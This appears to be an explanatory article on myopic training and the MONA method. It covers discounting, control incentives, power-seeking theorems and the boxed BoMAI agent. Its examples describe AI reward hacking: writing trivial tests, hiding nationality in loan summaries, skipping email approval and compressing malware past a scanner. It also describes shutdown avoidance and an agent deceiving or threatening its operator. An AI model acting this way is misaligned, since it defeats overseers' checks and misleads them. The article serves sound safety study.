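# Short-horizon rewards as a safety measure for AI systems that can plan, and the commercial pressures against them

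## What is a myopic reward function?

A myopic reward function rewards an AI system in training only for the near-term results of each action. Later results, good or bad, do not affect whether the system learns to repeat the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, success at the end of a long task reinforces the actions that led to it, which is how the system learns to plan. Some safety researchers propose removing this long-term reinforcement because a system that searches freely for distant rewards may find plans that no human would have approved, or even understood.

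The idea goes back at least to 2014, when Paul Christiano described "approval-directed agents", which take whichever action a human overseer would rate most highly on reflection. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues turned a related idea into a training method in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method trains an agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. A later reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), tested approval models learned from data and found that they kept the safety benefit but lost a good deal of capability.

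### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The system, or agent, takes an action, its surroundings respond, and it receives a reward, which is a number that scores how well things went. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to search for it by trying different ones. The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's standard textbook names trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two distinguishing features of RL. Delayed reward means that an action can affect rewards well after the next one.

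Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an agent's policy as the function that turns its internal state into an action. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which takes in the conversation so far and produces the next piece of text. Training changes the policy. A step is one action and the reward or response that follows it, and an episode is a whole run of steps on one task. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples.

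Suppose an assistant has to get a supplier to bring forward a delivery date. It looks up the old correspondence, writes to the supplier, does other chores for the user while it waits, and then reads the reply. An overseer (a person, another model or an automatic procedure) can score the email when it is sent, but only the reply will show whether it worked.

To judge the email, ordinary RL uses the return, which adds up the rewards from that action onwards:

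G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

r₁ is the reward immediately after the action, r₂ is the next one, and so on to the end of the episode. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. When γ is 1, delay doesn't shrink rewards, so the reply counts as much towards the email as if it had come immediately.

In outline, training involves running many episodes, working out the return that followed each action, and adjusting the policy so that actions with better returns become more likely. If emails that ask directly for a new date tend to bring agreement, the assistant learns to ask directly, even if nobody thought of this beforehand or can explain why it works. The assistant can learn to mislead the supplier in the same way, if misleading emails tend to bring agreement.

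Farquhar and colleagues describe myopic training as ordinary RL with one term removed. Ordinary RL trains an agent to choose the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, where "value" means the expected sum of all later rewards. The strictest form of myopic optimisation maximises only the immediate reward.

### Two ways to shorten a horizon

The horizon is the number of steps after an action over which rewards still count towards that action's value during training. A developer can shorten it by lowering the discount factor γ, which gives later rewards less weight, or by setting a cut-off after which rewards do not count.

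Discounting is the older device and is usually used for reasons unrelated to safety. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the mathematical reason is that in a task that never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the return finite (provided the rewards are bounded) and gives strong guarantees that certain standard algorithms will converge. As a side effect, discounting makes the agent short-sighted to a degree set by γ. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) works out the case of an agent that collects the same reward R at every step forever. The return is R/(1 − γ), so with R = 1 and γ = 0.9 it is 10, the same as counting ten steps in full and ignoring the rest. This is why 1/(1 − γ) is a rule of thumb for the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

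It is only a rule of thumb, because at γ = 0.9 about 35% of the total weight still lies beyond the tenth step, and at γ = 0.99 about 37% lies beyond the hundredth. The table gives a reward's weight at different delays, where a delay of 0 means the reward comes straight after the action.

| Delay in steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Cut-off after 10 rewards | γ = 0, or cut-off after 1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
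| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers both methods because setting γ = 0 and cutting off the return after one reward both remove every term after r₁.

Away from that extreme, a discount and a cut-off behave differently. Suppose the assistant has two drafts. The vague, pleasant one scores 0.6 with the overseer when it is sent, and the supplier's reply to it is worth nothing. The direct one scores 0.4, but ten steps later it brings a reply worth 1. At γ = 0.9 the direct draft has the higher return, 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75. At γ = 0.8 the reply adds only 0.11, so the vague draft has the higher return. But if the reply is worth 3, the direct draft is ahead again at γ = 0.8, with 0.72. A large enough later reward can always outweigh a discount in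 this way, whereas under a cut-off of five steps, the value of a reply that arrives after ten has no effect on which draft the assistant learns to send. Farquhar and colleagues prefer the cut-off for this guarantee and because it leaves nearby rewards close to full strength.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks when the cut-off is several steps away. Suppose the cut-off is five steps, the assistant sends a reminder four steps after the email, and the reply comes four steps after the reminder. The reply comes too late to count towards the email, but it counts towards the reminder and so changes how the assistant writes reminders. The overseer's score for the reminder counts towards the email, so the reply can still affect the email indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say the effects are hard to predict, but probably milder than those of training directly on the distant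 reward. A one-step horizon prevents this indirect effect.

### Three things that go by the name of myopia

In the example of the two drafts, training with a short horizon led the assistant to send the worse email. That need not happen, because "myopic" can describe three separate parts of the setup, and one part can be short-sighted while another is far-sighted.

A reward can arrive immediately and still depend on what the overseer expects to happen later. An overseer can score the email for its spelling and tone, which are fixed once it is sent, or for how likely it is to get the date changed, which requires a forecast. An overseer making that forecast might give the direct draft 0.9 and the vague one 0.3, in which case the direct draft wins even at γ = 0. This kind of forecast is the "non-myopic approval" in MONA's name.

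The horizon itself is how far training carries a reward back to earlier actions. The term "myopic reward function" refers to this horizon, which is a little misleading because the function that assigns the scores can be as far-sighted as the overseer can make it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines myopic training as training in which no updates to the system are based on outcomes beyond a limited time horizon. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 doesn't guarantee this. A developer could wait for the reply to the email, base the email's score on that reply, and enter the score as the email's immediate reward, and the assistant would still be learning from the reply.

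Finally, the trained system may have aims of its own, and the developer does not set these or how far ahead they reach. Farquhar and colleagues observe that language models trained only to predict the next word still produce coherent paragraphs. Similarly, an assistant trained with a one-step horizon might write its first email with the third in mind. Setting γ = 0 makes the training short-sighted by definition, but whether this also makes the system's aims short-sighted is an open question.

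### What counts as a step

How short a one-step horizon is depends on the size of the step, which the mathematics does not fix. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows steps to be any successive stages of decision, and its examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to choosing to go to graduate school. For a language model, there are at least three candidates for what counts as a step.

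The smallest unit that can count as a step is the token, the word or fragment of a word that the model produces at each pass. If each token is a step, an email of a few hundred words takes several hundred steps, and with a one-step horizon each token needs its own score. The next unit up is the turn, which is one message in a conversation or one call to an outside tool such as a search or a calendar. Ordinary training on human ratings of chatbot answers works at about this scale, since one rating covers the whole answer. The largest unit is the whole task, from the user's request to the finished result.

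Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the system gets either a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. They think the natural step is usually a turn of dialogue or a single web request. By this definition, the email is one step, however many tokens it has, because the assistant gets no response from outside until it has sent the email. Changing the delivery date takes many steps, and a developer cannot shorten the horizon just by calling the whole job one step.

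In a very common way of training, the model works through a task and receives one reward at the end, for instance for a program that runs or an answer that is correct. If the delivery job takes 40 steps and the only reward depends on whether the date moved, then without discounting, the first search through the correspondence has the same return as the last message, because both returns consist only of that final reward. The horizon is therefore 40 steps, even though the model receives a single score. If the developer moves on to jobs of 400 steps, the horizon becomes 400 without any change to γ.

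The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. A developer using a one-step horizon cannot follow this advice, since a reward for winning would teach the program only the final move. The developer has to score the earlier moves too, and accept the risk that the scores favour the wrong ones.

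### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Unlike winning at chess, most of what people want from an assistant has no exact definition, so the reward is a stand-in for it. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds and base their case for a short horizon on that distinction.

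In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to earn a high reward. Suppose the user scores the assistant's drafts and wrongly believes that the contract requires the supplier to pay a penalty for late delivery. A draft that repeats this mistake gets a higher score than one that corrects it, so the assistant learns to repeat the user's mistakes. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is well documented in language models trained on human ratings.

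Multi-step reward hacking requires an undesired strategy with several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for the high return but insufficient separately. Suppose the assistant first writes a checklist that an automatic grader will later use to mark the supplier's reply, and the overseer checks only that every item is relevant and correct. The assistant writes "the supplier answers" and "the supplier confirms the order number", then sends an email that asks for nothing more. The reply satisfies both items, but the delivery date doesn't change. The easy checklist earns little without a reply that satisfies it, and the weak email would have failed against a demanding checklist. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model uses the same strategy when it writes undemanding tests for a program and then a program that passes them.

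A one-step horizon removes the reward for writing the easy checklist, since the grader's later marks no longer count towards that step, but it doesn't remove the reward for the draft that flatters the user. Which hacks it prevents also depends on the size of the step. If one reward covered the checklist and the email, written together in a single step, the trick would be a single-step hack and the short horizon would not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make the step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. They justify trading one problem for the other on the grounds that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent.

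## Why would a shorter horizon make a planning system safer?

Writing an easy checklist is a preparatory act that brings little reward by itself but leads to more later, when a grader uses the checklist. Safety researchers worry about more serious preparatory acts, such as weakening a check on the system's own behaviour, or collecting money and access that the task doesn't need. These acts have an immediate downside but help at many later steps. Training reinforces them only if it credits enough of the later benefit to the earlier act, and a shorter horizon reduces that credit.

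### What a preparatory act is worth

Suppose a person has to approve every email the assistant sends, and the assistant comes across a setting that lets its emails skip approval. Changing the setting uses up a step that could have gone into the user's work, at a cost of c in lost reward. From k steps later, the assistant gets through its work faster and earns an extra b at every step. If the work continues indefinitely, the extra rewards are worth

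γᵏb + γᵏ⁺¹b + γᵏ⁺²b + … = γᵏb/(1 − γ)

at the time of the change. Training favours changing the setting when this sum is greater than c.

If c = 1, b = 0.1 and k = 10, the gain at γ = 0.9 is about 0.35, which is less than the loss c, so training discourages the change. At γ = 0.99 the gain is about 9.0, nine times the loss. The higher γ gives the first extra reward more weight (0.90 instead of 0.35) and makes later rewards fade ten times more slowly.

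However, γ = 0.9 is not always safe. If b is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the gain is about 1.05 and the change is worthwhile again. As with the two email drafts, discounting only raises the benefit needed to make the act worthwhile, whereas a cut-off after ten rewards makes the gain zero however large b is. A later cut-off has the same weakness as discounting. If 15 rewards count in full, five of the extra rewards fall inside the horizon, and they are worth 0.5 at b = 0.1 but 1.5 at b = 0.3.

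The same arithmetic applies to a system that trains on finite tasks without a discount. If the assistant changes the setting at the first step of a 40-step job, it collects the extra 0.1 thirty times, for a gain of 3. In a 400-step job, the gain is 39. Longer jobs therefore reward preparatory acts more, even if the developer changes nothing else.

A developer could instead try to raise c by penalising the assistant whenever someone notices that it has changed the setting, but changes that nobody notices would go unpenalised. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that because seeking power often leads to outcomes that training rewards, negative feedback could teach a system to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is monitoring it closely.

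Farquhar and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that learns to make a profit by using a computer and discovers that it can send out ransomware. A basic scanner for outgoing code catches the attack. But if the developer uses the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code, because doing so doesn't look any more useful to the overseer than leaving the code alone. This holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression. The main attraction of shortening the horizon is that it can remove the reward for a plan that nobody has detected.

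### Control incentives

Nobody can estimate b, c and k for every check an agent might weaken. With causal influence diagrams, we can find out which things an agent could gain by influencing without estimating any numbers. Such a diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for each reward and nodes for whatever else matters, with arrows from causes to their direct effects.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose an agent could choose its decision's effect on a variable X separately from the decision's other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this choice would affect the expected reward under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward.

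Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The researchers suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the change no longer affects the reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this design as a special case of MONA that drops the environment's own reward.

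Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper applies the test to an agent that acts many times. Let aᵢ be the action at step i, sᵢ the state it leads to and rᵢ the reward for that step. In ordinary RL, the reward at any later step j counts towards aᵢ, and there is a path to it through all the states in between:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval score count towards an action aᵢ. The action still affects later rewards by changing later states, but those rewards do not count towards it.

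| Does the agent have a control incentive on… | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| the state right after the action | Yes | Yes |
| the immediate reward | Yes | Yes |
| the approval score for the action | Not part of the setup | Yes |
| later states | Yes | No |
| later rewards | Yes | No |

If the assistant changes a setting today that lets next week's emails skip approval, the time saved can raise next week's rewards. Under ordinary RL, those rewards count towards today's change. Under MONA, the setting still affects next week's emails, but the time it saves doesn't reinforce the change.

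The "No" entries in the table are more conclusive than the "Yes" entries. If a diagram has no path through a variable, no set of numbers that fits the diagram can produce a control incentive on that variable. A path only means that some set of numbers would produce one, and Everitt and colleagues point out that their test cannot compare the strength of different incentives. So Theorem 3.1 does not show that ordinary RL makes manipulating every later state worthwhile, which depends on sums like the ones above.

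The "No" entries hold only if the diagram is right, and in particular only if nothing that happens later affects the approval score. If the overseer waits to see how the emails turn out before scoring the change of setting, there is a new path from the action through later states to the score, and the control incentive returns. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* describes a spectrum in which MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until at the far end the method recreates ordinary RL.

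A control incentive is narrower than the everyday word "incentive" suggests. The definition covers only changes that matter to the reward, so an agent may have no control incentive over X even if every optimal policy changes X as a side effect. For example, an agent with no incentive to disable a check might still disable it while doing something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes control incentives, which concern what would benefit an optimal policy, from intentions, which concern an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Theorem 3.1 is about what training rewards, and a trained system could still have aims that outlast the episode.

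### Power and the discount factor

Skipping approval would help the assistant with almost any job. Many alignment researchers expect power in general to be similarly useful. Their claim, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different goals will tend to try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with a very wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the claim into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and the discount factor plays a large part in them.

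"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and an agent that follows an optimal policy. It examines which actions are optimal for most reward functions. It defines "most" by taking a reward function, swapping its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting functions make each action optimal.

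One definition of a state's power is the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there. The definition leaves out the reward for the state itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state that lets the agent either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

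When the discount factor γ is 0, an optimal agent moves to whichever next state has the highest reward. If the rewards of all states are drawn independently from the same distribution, then in Turner and colleagues' main example, an action that keeps many options open is no more likely to be optimal than one that closes them off. One set of their results covers every γ from 0 to 1. It shows that keeping options open is optimal for at least as many reward functions as closing them off, provided that the options left by the first action include a copy of those left by the second and that some other conditions hold. They describe the necessary symmetries as hard to satisfy.

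The other set covers γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, and applies to many more environments. It implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, since shutdown is a single state the agent can't leave, while staying in operation gives it access to many others. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, at a point where going left means immediate death, most reward functions make it optimal to go another way, including functions unrelated to the game's usual score.

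A small made-up case shows what happens in between. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent can accept shutdown and remain in the shutdown state forever. Or it can avoid shutdown, spend one step in a corridor, and then settle permanently in the best of 999 other states. The share of reward functions for which accepting shutdown is optimal works out at 0.5 − 0.499γ:

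| γ | Share of reward functions that favour accepting shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

At γ = 0, the agent prefers shutdown if the shutdown state has a higher reward than the corridor, which is true for half of the reward functions. At γ = 1, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than all 999 alternatives. Shortening the horizon therefore removes the general pressure to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't create any pressure to accept it. Whether the developer's own reward function still favours avoiding shutdown at γ = 0 depends on how well the developer designed it.

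Power can still be useful to an agent with a short horizon. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that how much an action seeks power depends on the discount factor, γ, and suggests that more short-sighted agents might tend to accumulate short-term power while far-sighted ones accumulate long-term power. When γ is 0 and each move has only one possible result, the most powerful position is the one with the most possible next states. An agent with a horizon of a few steps could still gain by reaching such a position if it can use the extra options before the horizon ends.

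These theorems fall far short of predicting how any particular AI system will behave. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function rather than pick one at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that later work extended the results to some sub-optimal policies and to agents that learn goals of their own. The claim most relevant to long-horizon training, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture in the original paper, not a theorem.

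### An agent in a sealed room

An agent can plan more than one step ahead and still have no use for power in the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which plans over a whole episode and maximises the undiscounted sum of its rewards. It is myopic only in the sense that it ignores rewards after the current episode.

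BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all the rewards for that episode. Even a successful plan to take over the world would therefore add nothing to the total it maximises.

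The safety arguments for MONA and BoMAI both rely on a missing path in a causal diagram. MONA removes the path by limiting what training counts, while BoMAI uses walls to keep outside events from affecting the episode's rewards. An assistant with email access has no such walls, so a supplier or anyone else it writes to can do something that raises its reward before the episode ends. Ignoring rewards after the episode therefore provides much less safety for a connected agent, unless its episodes are too short for the outside world to respond.

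Even with the room, Cohen and colleagues find a gap in this argument. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it might wrongly conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that eventually alters the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the mistaken theory fits BoMAI's experience just as well as the correct one.

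Their solution is to penalise theories for the memory they use to predict what happens during an episode. A theory in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of the outside world during the episode. The correct theory can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, so it should need less memory. Cohen and colleagues prove that a severe enough penalty can make the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories as close to 1 as desired. They also prove that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over during some early episodes.

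The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- The correct theory of the environment, and a correct description of the mentor's behaviour, are among the possibilities that BoMAI considers from the start.
- Every sufficiently accurate but harmful theory needs more memory than the correct one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption requires BoMAI to simulate the entire world along with many alternative worlds, which no real computer could do. Cohen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for the second assumption. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. The safety result also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't establish when BoMAI would become harmless. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early that opening the door stops its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside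 world to make elaborate plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, has the same restrictions.

Cohen and colleagues conclude from the memory problem that, in practice, a causal diagram that suggests an agent will behave safely does not by itself guarantee that it will, because the agent acts on what it has learned about the world, which may differ from what the diagram shows. The same caution applies to Theorem 3.1.

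### Limits of the argument

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the unwanted act immediately lowers the assistant's score by c. But if the overseer rewards speed, changing the approval setting might raise the score straight away. In that case c is negative, and the assistant learns to change the setting at any horizon, including one step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent could stumble on the set-up for a longer hack this way, so they do not claim that myopic training rules out any class of reward hacks. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation, because long-term hacks that look good are hard to find in the real world. This judgement seems plausible, but they have no proof of it.

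They also show that a longer horizon can make an agent do worse. In a small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible total, 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the path that is better over two steps is much worse over three. The horizon gives only rough control over how well an agent plans, so a developer can't assume that each extra step adds a little capability and a little risk.

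A single action can also do great harm, such as deleting a company's backups or publishing its customer records. If that action is rewarded immediately, a short horizon does not remove the incentive to take it. Farquhar and colleagues say that the step should be safely smaller than what the agent would need to cause an unacceptably dangerous effect. A weak agent's step could still be long, but they expect this limit to be tight for a strongly superhuman agent, though they don't know how tight.

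The limit also applies to steps, which can take any amount of time. An agent that makes ten calls to outside tools every second reaches a ten-step horizon after one second. Another agent might start a month-long simulation and receive no response until it finishes. By Farquhar and colleagues' definition, that month is a single step. If the overseer scores the action on the finished result, everything the simulation did during the month counts in full toward the reward, even with a one-step horizon. A short horizon therefore does little to limit how far into the future an agent's rewarded actions can reach, unless the developer also limits what can happen within a step.

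Finally, the agent can gain by influencing the overseer's score, as the table for Theorem 3.1 shows. A MONA agent has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, whether or not it will. The overseer could ask the agent to explain each action before scoring it, but Farquhar and colleagues note that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

BoMAI has the same weakness. It gains from convincing the operator, so its answer only has to be correct as far as the operator can tell. It might even threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the operator can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. They think people can correct deception by trial and error, since an agent with no use for outside power gives them time to discover a bad answer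 and try again. People may not have that time with an assistant that sends its own emails, because a harmful email can do damage before anyone realises the overseer was wrong to approve it.

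## How can short-sighted training produce useful long-range behaviour?

Looking up old correspondence with a supplier earns no reward by itself. In ordinary RL, the assistant learns to do it because it leads to a better email and then a better reply, and some of the credit for the reply goes back to the search. A one-step horizon removes that credit along with the credit for weakening a check, so an assistant trained only on immediate rewards might never learn to look anything up. MONA replaces the lost guidance with an overseer's estimate, at each step, of how much the action will help later.

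### Three objectives

Suppose an agent in situation s takes an action a, which brings an immediate reward r(s, a) and leads to a new situation s′. Let V(s′) be the expected sum of all rewards from s′ to the end of the episode. The three kinds of training push the agent towards the action that maximises:

- in ordinary RL, r(s, a) + γV(s′)
- in strict myopic optimisation, r(s, a)
- in MONA, rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

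The term rᴵ is the instantaneous reward, normally whatever the environment already provides. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that it will often be zero for intermediate steps because the agent hasn't achieved anything yet. The term rᴬ is the overseer's non-myopic approval.

Approval replaces γV(s′) in the ordinary objective. Both terms concern the future, but ordinary RL learns V from what happened in training runs, including runs that succeeded for reasons nobody understands, while approval reflects only what the overseer expects. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues call ordinary RL's source of foresight "foresight-via-optimization" and the overseer's approval "foresight-via-reward".

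In the delivery job, an overseer might score the search 0.7 before it has produced anything, because they would want to know what the supplier promised last time. The overseer then scores the email on how likely it is to move the delivery date. The assistant learns the sensible plan of searching first and writing afterwards, even though the email's score never counted towards the search.

Two theorems in the MONA paper show what approval could achieve if it were exact and the training worked perfectly. If rᴬ equals the reward an optimal agent would earn from the next situation onwards, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the environment's own reward. This doesn't help with safety when that reward is flawed, because an optimal policy would include any hack that increases it. The other theorem is more useful. If rᴬ equals the reward a particular expert would earn by taking over after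 the action, the MONA agent earns on average at least as much as the expert. At each step, it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so it can do better than an agent that perfectly imitated the expert, which would only match them.

### One training update

MONA needs no new kind of model and very little new code. For a language-model agent, Farquhar and colleagues process the saved training runs before a standard update, which goes roughly as follows:

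1. The model works through a batch of tasks from start to finish. At each turn it sees the results of the earlier turns, as it would in normal use.
2. The developer splits each run into one-turn episodes. Each contains everything the model had in front of it and what it did next.
3. The overseer scores each turn on its immediate result and its expected usefulness. These can be two scores or a single one that covers both.
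4. The training algorithm makes outputs that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, using only each turn's own score.

Ordinary RL leaves out the splitting. Each turn then gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all the turns after it.

The overseer can score an action long after the run, which leaves time for methods that would be much too slow in live use. Farquhar and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments and entire research projects. The overseer can read everything up to the action, but must not base the score on how the rest of the run went. In the discussion below their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues suggest relaxing this rule for agents that operate a computer by letting the overseer see the screen immediately after the action. This would prevent some silly mistakes, such as approving a click on the wrong link. The change fits a one-step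 horizon because a MONA agent already has a control incentive on the state right after its action.

### Thorough tests and trivial tests

Suppose a model has two turns. In the first, it writes tests for a program, and an overseer scores the tests. In the second, it writes the program, and its score depends on how many of those tests the program passes. Thorough tests are harder to pass than trivial ones, which might check a sorting program only on a list that is already in order. The numbers in this example are invented, and later rewards are not discounted.

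| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Score for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for the tests in ordinary RL | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Credit for the tests in MONA | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ordinary RL teaches the model to write trivial tests, while MONA teaches it to write thorough ones. The MONA model's total is lower, 1.5 instead of 1.8, but its program is more likely to work.

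In this example, the overseer also needs to know much less under MONA. Trivial tests gain 0.4 in the second turn, so under ordinary RL the overseer would have to score thorough tests more than 0.4 higher to make up for it. An overseer is unlikely to do that without realising what the trivial tests are for. Under MONA, a lead of 0.1 is enough, and so is any smaller lead that isn't lost in the training noise.

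But this works only if the overseer scores thorough tests higher than trivial ones. Thorough tests cover harder cases, where mistakes are more likely. If the overseer notices a mistake and gives the thorough tests 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.9, MONA, too, teaches the model to write trivial tests. If the scores are equal, training favours neither kind, and the model's choice depends on its existing habits.

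Filan asked Lindner what would happen if trivial tests scored as well as comprehensive ones, since trivial tests can be perfectly correct and the overseer in the experiment was a language model told to check correctness. Lindner answered that equal scores wouldn't push a model to start writing trivial tests if it didn't already. He also thought the overseer probably scored comprehensive tests somewhat higher despite its instructions, and said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA's success in that experiment may therefore be partly due to a preference that wasn't in the overseer's instructions. Lindner considers such a preference realistic, because a person who couldn't judge the tests properly would still find it odd to see the same one ten times.

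MONA doesn't change how the model is trained on the second turn. The program's score is the last one, so both methods train that turn on that score alone, and the model can still cheat within it. Farquhar and colleagues describe programs that simply listed the expected answer to each test. They discouraged this with a penalty for long programs.

### Six ways to produce the approval score

The overseer in the example only looked at the tests and judged them. Developers could also produce approval in more elaborate ways, and Farquhar and colleagues list six, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

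1. The overseer imagines finishing the job personally, and approves an action if it would help with that.
2. The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does.
3. The overseer hands the forecast to a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer actually finishes the job, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward as the approval.
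5. The agent finishes the job in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the results.
6. The agent finishes the job in reality, and the overseer calculates the approval from the final reward just as ordinary RL would.

Having the overseer judge each action by imagining finishing the job personally is very restrictive, because the agent gets no credit for preparing something the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to forecast the agent's own progress, since evaluating a plan is easier than devising and executing one. They used approval based on such forecasts in their main experiments.

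A more powerful predictor can recognise good actions that the overseer would miss, but it may also recognise hacks and score them highly. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent summarises loan applications and then decides on them from the summary alone. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, which predicts the right answer. Traders in a prediction market might notice that the agent had hidden the nationality in its wording, and bet that the summary would lead to a high reward. The overseer would see a confident forecast and approve the summary without knowing what the forecast was based on.

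Filan argued more generally that an overseer has no reason to approve a hack if they don't see that it will lead to a good result, or if they recognise it as a hack. The danger arises when they can tell that an action will lead to a good result but not that it will do so by bad means. Lindner agreed, but found it hard to think of realistic cases where a person would be in that position.

If approval depends on the result after somebody finishes the job, an action can earn approval for reasons that no one has understood. This can bring back the hack in the coding example. There, the instantaneous reward would be the overseer's score for the tests, and the approval would be the result of the second turn. If the agent writes the program, thorough tests earn 1.5 and trivial tests earn 1.8, as in ordinary RL, despite the one-step horizon. If the overseer writes an honest program, it might pass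 80% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Trivial tests would still score higher, at 1.8 against 1.7, and the overseer would have completed the hack without noticing. Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step hacking return in a similar way when a frozen model made the loan decisions that determined the approval.

A simulator blocks some hacks by accident, because the agent can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. If the simulator were perfect, letting the agent finish the job in it would create much the same incentives as ordinary RL.

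Nobody has tested this ordering in a realistic setting. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* is a first step, testing five kinds of approval in a small grid game: exact scores, exact scores with added noise, misspecified scores, and scores from a learned classifier with and without calibration. These differ more in quality than in how much they depend on outcomes, so they don't correspond closely to the six methods. The learned score is the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of the hack. Training the classifier requires examples labelled as hacks, and nobody can label examples of a hack that hasn't been detected.

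### Choosing the step size and the horizon

A developer also has to decide how much the agent does between one score and the next. Small steps are easier to judge because the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less room to reach situations that no human has seen. But larger steps give the agent more freedom to find better ways of doing the work.

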